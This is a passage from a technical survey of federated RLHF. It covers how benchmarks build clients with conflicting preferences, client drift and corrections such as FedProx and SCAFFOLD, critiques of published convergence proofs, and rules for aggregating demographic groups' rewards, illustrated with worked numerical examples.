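Researchers rarely have data in which several groups judged the same open-ended answers, so they build clients from datasets collected for other purposes. How they build them determines whether the clients' preferences differ at all.

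**Splits by topic.** For question answering, Wu and colleagues use Reddit questions from 18 subject areas and treat the answer with more likes as the preferred one. They divide the questions among 200 simulated clients using a Dirichlet distribution, which draws random shares that add up to one. Its parameter controls how uneven the shares are, and their value of 0.3 gives some clients far more of a subject than others. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* reports that 27% of the papers it covers use Dirichlet splits, more than any other method.

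Such a split gives clients different inputs but doesn't make their preferences conflict. The likes came from Reddit's readers, and a question keeps the same label whichever client receives it. If readers of a cooking forum like shorter answers than readers of a physics forum, one model can learn both preferences because it can tell the subject from the question. The benchmark can therefore test how well a method works when clients have different topics.

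The Reddit split contains no conflicting preferences, so it cannot show how well a method handles them, although Wu and colleagues use it for that purpose. They report that their method does better overall on this task with several selectors than with one, while the single selector usually does better on summaries, where they consider differences in preference unimportant. The advantage of several selectors on the Reddit task may come from easier training on related topics, or from the vote among them.

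**Splits by annotator.** The summarisation data consist of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that human annotators compared. Because the dataset records who made each comparison, a researcher can treat each annotator as a client. Wu and colleagues did this with 53 annotators and called differences in preference "not critical", since the annotators had met occasionally to reach a consensus. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* uses 34 annotators from the same dataset but describes their differences as genuine.

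Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in this dataset and in two synthetic ones:

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs on which at least 30% of users depart from the majority | How often each user matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Five human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated style preferences | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight existing reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

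Noise alone could produce the apparently substantial disagreement in the figures for the Reddit summaries. Suppose that all five annotators judged every pair and had identical preferences, that 43% of the pairs were toss-ups, and that each annotator made mistakes on 3% of the rest. At least one annotator would then disagree with the majority on about 48% of pairs, and at least two would on 27%. Each would match the majority about 85% of the time. These three statistics therefore cannot show whether the annotators' preferences differed.

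Splitting the data by annotator is a realistic test of whether a method can find weak differences among real people in noisy data. However, if the method fails to improve on a shared model, the reason may be that the annotators differed little. The split also provides little evidence about demographic groups, because each client is a single paid worker and the organisers encouraged the workers to judge alike.

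**Synthetic preferences.** To ensure that preferences conflict, researchers define them themselves. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) describes how, for P-SOUPS, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers under instructions such as to choose the one that an elementary school student could easily understand. The instructions covered three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style), with two opposed instructions for each.

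The benchmark in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* is even cleaner. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of about 52,000 prompts. For half of the prompts, the answers differ in level (elementary or PhD), and for the other half, they differ in whether they are humorous. The 40 simulated clients form four groups, one for each combination of preferences on level and humor, so any two groups share either one preference or none.

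Because the researchers know each client's true preference, they can check whether a method recovers the groups, and they can vary the groups' sizes. But the simulated clients never make mistakes, each pair differs in one planned way, and no answer is clearly better for everyone. These conditions leave as much room as possible for local training to improve a shared model. In the paper's experiments, a few steps of local training raise the model's accuracy from about 50% to 92% on the balanced synthetic data, while many more steps raise it only from 61% to 63% on data from human annotators.

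PersonalLLM lies between the extremes. It simulates users with reward models that other developers had already trained. The models' preferences often agree, but at least one model matches the majority only a third of the time. This makes the dataset useful for studying minority preferences, although nobody knows whether that model's preferences resemble those of any group of people.

Image benchmarks create conflict more crudely. *FedDAG* (2026) replaces some clients' labels with the next class in the list, so that a handwritten 3 is labelled as a 4. In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026), some clients sort digits into odd and even, while others sort the same digits by whether they are below five. The conflict is real, but arbitrary relabelling doesn't reproduce how groups of people with different political views disagree. Such groups still agree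 about most answers, and their disagreements are related to one another.

Synthetic data can also make the evaluation circular. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most evaluations rely on fixed rules or on a language model simulating a user. If one language model generates the preferences and a similar one scores the results, a high score may reflect only the two models' shared assumptions about what a user, for example an elementary school student, would like.

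The opinion surveys used in the group-scoring loop avoid several of these problems. They record real differences between groups on the same questions, and averaging over many respondents removes much of the noise from individuals. But the answers are multiple-choice, which Dong and colleagues consider too far from how people use language models. They note that PRISM, a dataset of diverse people's preferences between language model answers, is closer to real use but too small for modelling individual annotators well. A direct test of federated RLHF on demographic disagreement would need members of several groups to judge the same free-text answers, with some judgements repeated to measure noise.

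## How differences between clients affect training

When clients' preferences conflict, the best shared model is a compromise between them. FedAvg may fail to reach that compromise because of client drift, in which each client's copy of the model moves towards that client's own optimum between averaging steps. A better training procedure can remove drift, but not the need for a compromise, which comes from the clients' data.

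### A worked example of client drift

Suppose a model has a single parameter x and two clients count equally. Client 1's loss is ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. Client 2's loss is 2(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1. The slopes are x − 1 and 4(x + 1), and the shared optimum is where they sum to zero. Solving 5x + 3 = 0 gives x = −0.6, which is nearer to Client 2's optimum because Client 2's loss rises more steeply.

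In each round of FedAvg, both clients start from the shared x and take K steps of size η. Each step multiplies Client 1's distance from its optimum by 1 − η and Client 2's by 1 − 4η. After K steps, the two copies are

x₁ = 1 + a(x − 1), with a = (1 − η)^K

x₂ = −1 + b(x + 1), with b = (1 − 4η)^K

and the server replaces x with their average. Training settles where this average equals the x that the round began with. Solving x = ½(x₁ + x₂) gives

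x = (b − a) / (2 − a − b)

With η = 0.1 and one local step, a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, so x = −0.3/0.5 = −0.6, which is the shared optimum. With ten local steps, a = 0.349 and b = 0.006, so x is about −0.21.

| Local steps per round | Where FedAvg settles | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 2 | −0.54 | 1.19 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 6 | −0.34 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
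| 10 | −0.21 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The formula is a weighted average of the two clients' optima, with weights 1 − a and 1 − b. Each client's weight is the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that it covers in a round. With one step, the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, in proportion to the steepness of the losses. With very many steps, both clients reach their optima, so the server averages 1 and −1, and the result no longer reflects that Client 2's loss is steeper.

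Taking more local steps reduces communication. Starting from x = 1, FedAvg needs 18 rounds to come within 0.01 of its final value with one local step per round, but only three rounds with ten. Reducing the step size η reduces the error. With ten local steps, training settles at −0.556 when η is 0.01 and at −0.596 when η is 0.001. For small η, training with K local steps settles about 0.48(K − 1)η from the shared optimum.

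In this example, the error arises only because the two losses differ in curvature as well as in their optima. If Client 2's loss were ½(x + 1)², the shared optimum would be 0, and FedAvg would settle there for any number of local steps.

In the earlier example, the two groups supply 60% and 40% of the comparisons and pick answer A 90% and 20% of the time. If the model's only parameter is the reward gap z between the answers, the slope of a group's loss is σ(z) − P, where P is the group's probability of picking A. The curvature is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which does not depend on P, so both losses have the same curvature at any given z. The shared optimum is a gap of 0.49, and FedAvg with ten local steps of size 0.1 also reaches 0.49 to two decimal places. If the groups instead trained almost to convergence in every round, FedAvg would take the weighted average of their separate gaps, 2.20 and −1.39,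 and get 0.76. The model would then predict that people pick A 68% of the time instead of 62%.

Clients can therefore disagree severely about a question and still drift very little. This is not guaranteed for larger models, because clients that ask different questions have losses with different curvature, and in a neural network the curvature also depends on the labels.

### Early experiments and proofs

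Research on drift began with clients whose data differed but did not conflict. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, trained small networks on three ten-class datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs and spoken keywords. They divided each dataset evenly among ten clients. In one condition each client had a random sample, in another it had examples from only two classes, and in a third from only one. For comparison, they trained the same networks centrally, with batches ten times as large to match the averaging over ten clients.

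With random samples, FedAvg came close to central training. With skewed data, it lost the following number of percentage points of accuracy when clients trained for one epoch per round:

| Data on each client | Digits | Photographs | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, large batches | 2.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| One class, large batches | 6.5 | 37.7 | 43.6 |
| One class, small batches | 11.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 |

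Training for five epochs per round instead of one made almost no difference. One epoch already contained many steps, so this is only weak evidence against drift as the explanation. For the photographs, smaller batches meant ten times as many steps per epoch and a larger loss of accuracy with one class per client. A larger loss would be expected from drift, but smaller batches also make each step noisier.

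Zhao and colleagues measured the weight divergence, which is the distance between the federated network's parameters and the central network's, relative to the size of the latter. They proved an upper bound on it that grows with the difference between each client's class frequencies and the overall frequencies. Summed over ten equally common classes, that difference ranges from 0 to 1.8. Accuracy on the photographs was 81% at 0, 80% at 0.72, 74% at 1.44 and 44% at 1.8, so most of the loss came near the maximum skew. Giving every client a small common dataset, equal to 5% of the total, raised accuracy by about 30%, but this requires some data that every client is allowed to see.

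All the clients in these experiments would have labelled a given photograph the same way, and central training produced a single network that worked for all of them. The entire loss of accuracy therefore came from the training procedure.

Early mathematical work focused on identically distributed clients because this assumption simplifies the proofs, but Kairouz and colleagues point out that it almost never holds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* and allowed some clients to miss rounds. They proved that FedAvg still reaches the shared optimum, with an error proportional to 1/T after T local steps. The proof requires that every client's loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl that is nowhere flat), that gradients and their noise are bounded, and that the step size shrinks over time.

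Differences between clients enter their bound through

Γ = F* − Σ p_g F_g*

where F* is the lowest possible value of the weighted average loss and F_g* is the lowest possible loss of client g alone. With all clients taking part, the error bound is proportional to a sum that includes 6LΓ + 8(K − 1)²G², where L measures how quickly the gradients can change and G bounds their size. A larger Γ means slower training, but the error still goes to zero.

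Γ is also the average extra loss from sharing one model. It is 0.8 in the example with two curves and about 0.27 nats in the preference example. This loss remains even when the shared model reaches F*.

Li and colleagues also proved that the shrinking step size is necessary. They constructed a regression problem in which FedAvg with a fixed step size and more than one local step stops at a distance from the optimum proportional to (K − 1)η, as in the worked example. This happens even when every client computes exact gradients. *Faster Federated Learning with Decaying Number of Local SGD Steps* (2023) instead fixes η and reduces K as training proceeds. For strongly convex losses, the remaining error is then of order η, as in ordinary training with a fixed step size.

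Li and colleagues' theory also predicts that the number of communication rounds first falls and then rises as K increases. In their tests with logistic regression, they saw this pattern on datasets with unequal amounts of data per client but not on a balanced dataset of digits, and they did not explain why. The theorem's assumptions hold for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

### Correcting the drift

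**FedProx** discourages each client from moving far from the shared model θ_t that it received. Its local objective is

F_g(θ) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ_t‖²

where a larger μ pulls the client back more strongly. FedProx also lets slow clients return unfinished work. The condition, which *Leveraging Learning Metrics for Improved Federated Learning* (2023) sets out, is that the gradient of this objective has fallen to at most a chosen fraction of its initial size.

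The original paper, *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018), tested the penalty on four synthetic datasets with 20 local epochs per round. Without the penalty, convergence worsened as the clients' data differed more. The penalty helped when the data differed a lot, but it could slow training when the data were similar.

In the worked example, FedProx reduces the error but does not remove it. If both clients minimise their local objectives exactly, training settles at −0.23 for μ = 1 and at −0.52 for μ = 10. With μ = 10, each round closes 19% of the distance to the final value. FedAvg with one local step closes 25% per round and settles at the correct point.

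**SCAFFOLD** estimates the direction of the drift and subtracts it. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, gave every client a correction c_g, an estimate of its own gradient, and gave the server the average c of these estimates. A local step becomes

θ_g ← θ_g − η(∇F_g(θ_g) − c_g + c)

At the shared optimum of the worked example, Client 1's gradient is −1.6 and Client 2's is 1.6, so c is 0. Once the estimates are accurate, each client subtracts its own gradient and so stays at the shared optimum for any number of local steps. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise defines each client's ideal correction as the one that cancels its gradient at the shared optimum.

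Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that FedAvg's slowdown is unavoidable in some cases. They measured differences between clients with two constants, G and B, such that

(1/N) Σ ‖∇F_g(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(θ)‖²

for N clients and every θ. At the shared optimum the last term is zero, so G must be at least as large as the typical client gradient there, which is 1.6 in the worked example. They constructed strongly convex losses for which FedAvg's error after R rounds is at least of order G²/R², even if all clients take part and compute exact gradients. SCAFFOLD's guarantees need no limit on G or B. They also found that FedProx has no theoretical advantage over FedAvg in the special case where the clients have very similar optima and exact gradients.

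In each round, SCAFFOLD sends a second list of numbers, the same length as the model's parameter list, in both directions between the server and clients. Every client must also store its correction between rounds, which is easier for demographic groups than for phones that take part only once.

**FedNova** (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) deals with clients that take different numbers of steps. If the step size is small, plain averaging gives each client an influence proportional to its number of steps. If Client 1 takes ten steps per round and Client 2 takes two, training settles where 10(x − 1) + 2 · 4(x + 1) = 0, at about 0.11, and reducing the step size further does not help. FedNova divides each client's update by its number of steps before averaging, which brings the result back to −0.6.

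This problem can be easy to miss when groups supply different amounts of data. If every client trains for the same number of epochs with the same batch size, a country with twice as many examples takes twice as many steps. If the server also weights countries by the size of their datasets, that country has four times the influence. FedNova does not correct drift due to curvature. If both clients take ten steps of size 0.1, FedNova makes the same updates as FedAvg and settles at −0.21.

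None of these methods reliably improves on FedAvg in practice. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, the benchmark with six ways of splitting data, compared all three with FedAvg and found that no method was best in every case.

### Pretrained models and changing samples of clients

Later work suggested that drift is less of a problem for models that start from pretrained parameters. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared random and pretrained starting points on four standard federated benchmarks in *Where to Begin?*. Starting from a pretrained model improved accuracy and reduced the harm done by differences between clients.

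Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a less encouraging result. When they took an image network already trained centrally on the photographs and continued training it with FedAvg on skewed data, its accuracy fell. Their clients had at most two classes each, so pretraining may help when clients differ moderately but fail when they differ this much. The newer result is more relevant to RLHF, because the policy is always a pretrained model. But pretraining cannot resolve a disagreement about labels, because the starting point does not change which answer each group prefers.

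Karimireddy and colleagues found that part of the problem came from how researchers ran FedAvg. If clients take smaller local steps and the server multiplies their average update by a factor greater than one, the clients drift less while the shared model still makes progress.

Their analysis also separates client drift from the error caused by sampling only some clients in each round. *FedEve* (2025) calls this sampling error "period drift" because the sampled clients' average objective changes from round to round. In the worked example, suppose the server picks one of the two clients at random in each round and that client takes a single step of size 0.1. There is no client drift because there are no extra local steps, but the shared parameter still fluctuates around −0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

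*FedEve* finds period drift particularly harmful when clients differ strongly. Its method combines a prediction from earlier rounds with the update from the current clients, so that the two kinds of error partly offset each other. The method was designed for large populations of devices. With only a handful of demographic groups, the server can avoid period drift by including every group in every round.

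### Clients that train policies on their own preferences

In some versions of federated RLHF, each client trains its own copy of the policy, so client drift affects the language model directly. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general framework of this kind. Each client g takes K steps of reinforcement learning on the reward R_g⁰ + λH_g, where R_g⁰ is a basic reward, H_g is the client's own human feedback, and λ is the weight on that feedback. The server then averages the policies with equal weights. The aim is to maximise J, the clients' average expected reward.

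Their convergence theorem assumes that every client's objective is smooth with constant L, that gradients are no larger than G and have noise of variance at most σ², and that feedback is no larger than H_max. It also assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant m, which means that J has no flat regions except at its maximum. With N clients, T rounds and η = 1/(LK), the theorem states that

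E[J* − J(θ̄)] ≤ (L/(mT))(J* − J(θ₀)) + (G² + σ²)/(2mN) + (L/m)λH_max

where θ̄ is the average of the shared parameters over all rounds.

No term in this bound measures how much the clients disagree. G and H_max limit the size of gradients and feedback, and they could be just as large if all the clients were identical. The last term does not shrink with more rounds or more clients, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence to the optimum when human feedback has any weight.

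The proof also omits the drift term without justification. It treats the term as negligible because η is small, but the theorem sets η so that ηK = 1/L for any number of local steps K, and the term does not become negligible. The two clients from the worked example show that the theorem is wrong as stated. In this counterexample, each client's reward is minus its loss, there is no human feedback or noise, and there are many copies of both clients in equal numbers. Here L = 4, so ten local steps require η = 0.025, and training settles at −0.49 instead of −0.6. The theorem's bound goes to zero as rounds and clients increase, but the true gap stays at about 0.015. These losses satisfy all the theorem's assumptions between −1 and 1, and training that starts in that range stays there.

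Fan and colleagues ran two experiments with simulated feedback. In the first, ten MovieLens users acted as clients, and a small network learned to predict whether each user would give a film at least four stars. The reported global accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds. The paper describes global accuracy as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but the best client reached only 75.3% in the last round, and an average cannot exceed its highest value. The rank correlation between predicted and actual preferences ranged from 0.06 to 0.61 across users. The network received the user's ID as an input, so two users could rate the same film differently without giving the network conflicting labels.

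The second experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 to write film reviews. Five clients each had about 10,000 reviews and a reward that combined fluency with positive sentiment. The weight on sentiment ranged from 0.1 for the first client to 0.9 for the last. The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 in five rounds and overtook that of a centrally trained model after about 1,500 samples. This was a single run, and the clients differed only in how they weighted the two qualities, with none favoring negative reviews. The experiment cannot show how much disagreement affects training because it included no comparison in which all clients had the same weights, or opposed ones.

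Client drift also arises if clients use DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed FedAvg with K local DPO steps and S participating clients per round. Differences between clients enter through κ², an upper limit on the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the gradient of the shared loss. After R rounds, the theorem limits the average squared gradient of the shared loss to

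2(F(θ₀) − F*)/(ηKR) + 8Lησ²/S + 16L²η²Kκ² + 16L²η²K²σ²/S

The third term is the effect of differences between clients. It grows with the number of local steps and vanishes as the step size shrinks. A small gradient means only that training has reached a flat point of the shared loss, which may not be the lowest point.

The printed proof does not establish the third term. It arrives at 2κ², which does not depend on the step size, and then replaces it with the stated term plus a noise term "by choosing η small". Both of these terms shrink with η, so for small enough η they add up to less than 2κ² and cannot replace it in an upper bound. The problem arises because the proof adds up the clients' differences from the shared gradient before they can cancel. The general conclusion is still plausible, because the analysis by Karimireddy and colleagues covers non-convex losses and needs only smoothness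 and limited differences between gradients, both of which Jiang assumes. Jiang also states that no algorithm can in general get below a bound of order Kκ²/S. This contradicts the upper bound, which goes to zero if the step size shrinks and the number of rounds grows fast enough.

For DPO specifically, the paper adds an explicit formula for the smoothness constant, L = (β²C + 2β)ζ²H. Here H is the length of the sequence of choices, β is DPO's penalty setting, ζ² limits the size of the gradient at each choice, and C reflects how strongly the choices depend on one another. The formula implies that longer answers require smaller steps. The derivation assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters before normalisation, which is not true of a transformer.

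Jiang tested DistilGPT-2, a model with about 82 million parameters, with five clients that each held 120 pairs of answers. On comparisons from Reddit, the final gradient measure was about 0.87 with one local step per round, 0.096 with three and 0.039 with six. More local training helped because the step size was only 0.0001, so drift was small and the main problem was slow progress. The measure also fell as more clients took part in each round, from about 0.56 with one client to 0.29 with three and 0.10 with all five.

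The experiment did not vary κ. The clients held separate slices of the same dataset, and nothing in the design made their preferences conflict. The results support the predictions about local steps and participation but provide no evidence on the effect of heterogeneity.

### Different environments and different rewards

In federated reinforcement learning outside language models, clients can also differ in what the same action leads to. For example, a robot's movement may work on carpet but fail on ice. Jiang cites Jin and colleagues (2022), who averaged clients' policies or their estimates of future reward and analysed how differences between environments limit the quality of the resulting policy.

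Some results that Fan and colleagues review seem to contradict this. Woo and colleagues (2023) proved that heterogeneity among agents can speed up learning, but their agents share an environment and explore different parts of it, so together they collect more useful data. Wang and colleagues (2024) used momentum to obtain exact convergence in very different environments, but this means reaching a solution of the averaged problem, which may still serve some clients badly.

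Language models avoid the environmental part of this problem. After the policy chooses a word, the next state is simply the text so far with that word added, whoever the client is. Clients can differ in the questions they ask and in the rewards they give. If they all score answers to the same questions, the averaged objective is

Σ p_g E_π[r_g(x, y)] = E_π[Σ p_g r_g(x, y)]

where E_π is the average over answers from policy π. Maximising the groups' average expected reward is therefore the same as training one policy on the average of their rewards. Averaging separately trained policies is an indirect way to solve this problem, and it introduces drift.

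### When only the server trains the policy

The survey loop uses the direct method. The groups return only scores and have no copies of the policy that could move towards their own optima, so the policy has no client drift. PPO takes several steps on each batch, but every step uses the combined reward. With plain gradient steps and averaged rewards, the procedure corresponds to FedAvg with one local step and all clients present, which is the case where the worked example reaches −0.6.

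However, a form of period drift can return if some groups don't respond. If Nigeria's client misses a batch and the server averages the remaining rewards, that update reflects the preferences of the other countries.

Client drift can still occur earlier, when the groups train the preference predictor with FedAvg. It is less likely here because the predictor receives examples of a group's answers as input and can learn different predictions for different groups. If one set of parameters is best for every client, FedAvg can converge to it with any number of local steps. In the worked example, the average of two identical optima is the same optimum. This may help explain why six local epochs per round did no visible harm in *PluralLLM*. A small predictor may still have to compromise between groups, and any drift would then distort the rewards and, through them, the policy. SCAFFOLD would be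 a practical remedy if tests showed a problem.

Neither a drift correction nor training on the server makes the averaged objective fair. In the worked example, FedAvg with six local steps settles at −0.34, where the clients' losses are 0.90 and 0.87. Removing the drift moves the model to −0.6 and lowers the average loss from 0.88 to 0.80, but Client 1's loss rises to 1.28 while Client 2's falls to 0.32. The losses at six steps were nearly equal only by coincidence, and with ten steps Client 2 has the higher loss. Protecting the worst-served group requires an objective designed to do so.

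## Rules for combining the groups' rewards

The server in the survey loop must combine the groups' rewards for each answer into a single number for PPO. In the earlier example, the policy's answer (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) received Wasserstein rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 from three groups. A combined reward is meaningful only relative to those of other answers, so the table also includes two other possible answers to the same question.

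| Answer | Policy's probabilities | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| B | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Going from A to B lowers Group 2's reward by 0.10 and raises Group 3's by the same amount. C matches Group 1's predicted shares exactly.

### Average, minimum and maximum

With N groups, the average rule is R = (1/N) Σ r_g. Under this rule, A and B each score 0.85 and C scores 0.87, so training moves towards C. The rule uses every group's reward, and a gain of 0.1 counts the same whichever group receives it. Averaging also partly cancels random errors in the groups' rewards.

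*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* raises the usual objection to averaging, that it can hide the needs of particular groups. With the Wasserstein reward, a group's opinions can have no effect at all on which answer scores highest. The Wasserstein distance adds up the differences between two distributions' cumulative shares, which are the share choosing the first option, the share choosing one of the first two, and so on. The number with the smallest total distance to several others is their median, so the answer with the highest average reward has the median cumulative share at each step. In the example, the groups' first cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and their second are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5. The medians are 0.5 and 0.7, which give answer C. Group 3 could move entirely to the last option without changing this result. If more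 than half of the groups had identical opinions, the best answer under the average rule would match those opinions, whatever the other groups thought.

The minimum rule, R = min r_g, gives A 0.70, B 0.80 and C 0.75, so it ranks B first. Its appeal is that no group receives less than the combined reward. But a small gain for one group can outweigh large losses for the others, since the rule ranks an answer that earns 0.71 from everyone above one that earns 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70. Only the lowest reward affects training on a given answer, so if Group 3's preference predictor is wrong, its mistakes affect the policy and no other group's reward offsets them. And if no answer could serve Group 3 better, better answers for Groups 1 and 2 would not raise the combined reward.

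The maximum rule, R = max r_g, gives A and B a reward of 0.95 each and C a reward of 1.00. A perfect match with any one group earns the full reward, so training tends to move the policy towards whichever group it already resembles most. The rule might suit a system that only has to please one of several audiences. For a model that all the groups share, it is useful mainly as a comparison in experiments.

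### A family of rules controlled by one number

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, connect these three rules with a single formula:

R = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σ exp(α r_g) )

At α = 0, R is defined as the average of the groups' rewards. R approaches the minimum as α becomes very negative and the maximum as α becomes very large.

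| Rule | A | B | C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | B |
| α = −10 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 | B |
| α = −1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | C |
| Average (α = 0) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | C |
| α = 10 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | C |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | C |

The derivative of R with respect to one group's reward measures that group's influence:

∂R/∂r_g = exp(α r_g) / Σ_j exp(α r_j)

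For answer A, the three groups' influences are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38 when α is −1, and 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82 when α is −10. An α of −1 therefore changes little when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it would have a much stronger effect if they ranged from 0 to 100. In the example, the best answer switches from C to B only near α = −6.4. Whoever picks α has to know the scale of the rewards and decide how much average reward to give up for the worst-served group.

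Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision:

- Monotonicity: if one group's reward rises and the others stay the same, the combined reward rises.
- Symmetry: swapping two groups' rewards changes nothing.
- Continuity: small changes in rewards never cause a jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: a group that gives two answers the same reward has no effect on which of them ranks higher. Group 1 is in this position when the choice is between A and B.
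- Translation independence: adding a constant to the rewards does not change the ranking of answers.
- The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle: moving reward from a better-served group to a worse-served one, without making their rewards more unequal, improves the result.

They state that only this family, up to transformations that preserve the ranking, satisfies all six. That claim is too broad, because the transfer principle holds only for negative α. Going from A to B is such a transfer, but the average rule ranks A and B equally, and the rule with α = 10 ranks A above B. The minimum and maximum also fail strict monotonicity. If Group 1's reward for A rose from 0.95 to 1, the minimum would still be 0.70.

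### Weights based on past rewards

A fixed α responds only to the rewards for the current answer. The adaptive rule in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* also takes into account how well the policy has served each group so far. Srewa and colleagues give the full procedure in APPA, where the server does the following for each batch:

1. It computes a weight for each group from the group's past score h_g, using a reversed softmax with temperature T = 0.1, so that a lower score gives a higher weight:

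 w_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ_j exp((1 − h_j)/T)

2. It computes the fairness index 1/(1 + CoV²) for each answer and averages it over the batch.

3. If the average index is at least 0.99, it uses the average rule. Otherwise the combined reward is

 R = log( (1/N) Σ exp(w_g r_g) )

4. After the PPO update, it replaces h_g with 0.8 h_g + 0.2 r̄_g, where r̄_g is the group's average reward in this batch.

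If the past scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, then (1 − h_g)/T is 0.5, 1 and 3, and the weights are about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82. Each gap of 0.1 between two groups' scores multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 2.7. When a lagging group catches up, its weight falls. The moving average keeps one unusual batch from dominating, but three batches replace about half of the old score. All scores start at zero, so the groups have equal weights in the first batch. If their average rewards were 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 in every batch, the weights would be 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44 in the second batch and 0.08, 0.13 and 0.78 after ten.

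The formula in step 3 looks like Park and colleagues' formula, but it works differently. Its derivative is

∂R/∂r_g = w_g exp(w_g r_g) / Σ_j exp(w_j r_j)

Because w_g and r_g both lie between 0 and 1, the factor exp(w_g r_g) is between 1 and about 2.7. In the example it is 1.07, 1.11 and 1.78, while the largest weight is twelve times the smallest. The rule is therefore close to an average of the rewards weighted by w_g.

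The exponents are positive, like those of Park's rule with a positive α, which favours better-served groups. With equal weights of one third, the three groups would have 34.4%, 33.9% and 31.7% of the total influence, slightly favouring Group 1. With the weights in the example, Group 3 has the largest exponent because its weight is much larger, and its share of the influence is 88% instead of 82%. The help for lagging groups therefore comes from the weights. The exponential increases that help when the weights differ a lot and slightly reduces it when they are nearly equal.

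Park's rule with α = −10 gives the three groups influences of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82, the same as APPA's weights, although Srewa and colleagues write that giving more weight to badly served groups is "a behavior that cannot be achieved with a single fixed α". The two match because APPA's reversed softmax is proportional to exp(−h_g/T), so it is Park's derivative with α = −1/T and with past scores in place of current rewards. If the policy changes slowly, h_g is close to the group's average reward, and a weighted average with APPA's weights pushes the policy towards a higher "soft minimum" of those averages. Unlike Park's rule, APPA weights a group by its record over many answers.

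The axioms do not carry over to the adaptive rule. The rule isn't symmetric on a single answer, because its weights depend on each group's past scores. It can also violate the transfer principle. If a group with low past scores receives a high reward for one answer, raising that reward further still counts for more than raising the lower reward of a group with better past scores.

### The threshold

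For answer A, the rewards have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.108, so the fairness index is 0.984. The 2025 version of the rule, with a threshold of 0.9, would use the plain average here, while APPA, with a threshold of 0.99, would use the adaptive weights. With a threshold of 0.9, the adaptive weights are rarely used. If two groups received a perfect reward of 1, the third group's reward would have to fall below 0.43 for the index to drop below 0.9, but only below 0.80 for it to drop below APPA's threshold.

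Srewa and colleagues set the fairness index threshold at 0.99 to keep the adaptive rule active for most of training and return to the average once the groups' rewards are nearly equal. In the example, the adaptive weights rank B highest and C second. But B's fairness index is 0.993, so a policy that gave only answers like B would trigger the average rule, which ranks C above B. C's index is 0.986, so a shift to answers like C would bring back the adaptive weights. The threshold can therefore keep the policy near the boundary between the two rules instead of letting it settle on either rule's best answer.

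The index can also stay high when one group among many is neglected. If 59 groups receive 0.95 and one receives 0.50, the index is 0.996, so the server uses the plain average. If the groups take turns at being served worst, the index is low on every question, but this is harmless because their past scores are similar, which keeps the adaptive rule close to an average.

Switching rules changes the scale of the reward too. If all three groups' rewards for A rise by 0.01, the average rises by 0.01 but the adaptive R rises by only about 0.004. With 60 groups, the adaptive R would rise by less than 0.0005. A fixed KL penalty would therefore restrict the policy far more under the adaptive rule. Srewa and colleagues standardise the rewards within each batch before the PPO update. Standardising removes the problem if the software adds the penalty afterwards, but not if the reward already includes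 it.

### Related methods for protecting the worst-served clients

Research on federated learning arrived at a similar rule by asking who will use the finished model. Ordinary federated training assumes that future users will resemble the pooled training data. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) treats the future mixture of clients as unknown and looks for a model that does well on any mixture. In the form that *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) gives, the problem is

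min_θ max_{λ ∈ Λ} Σ λ_g F_g(θ)

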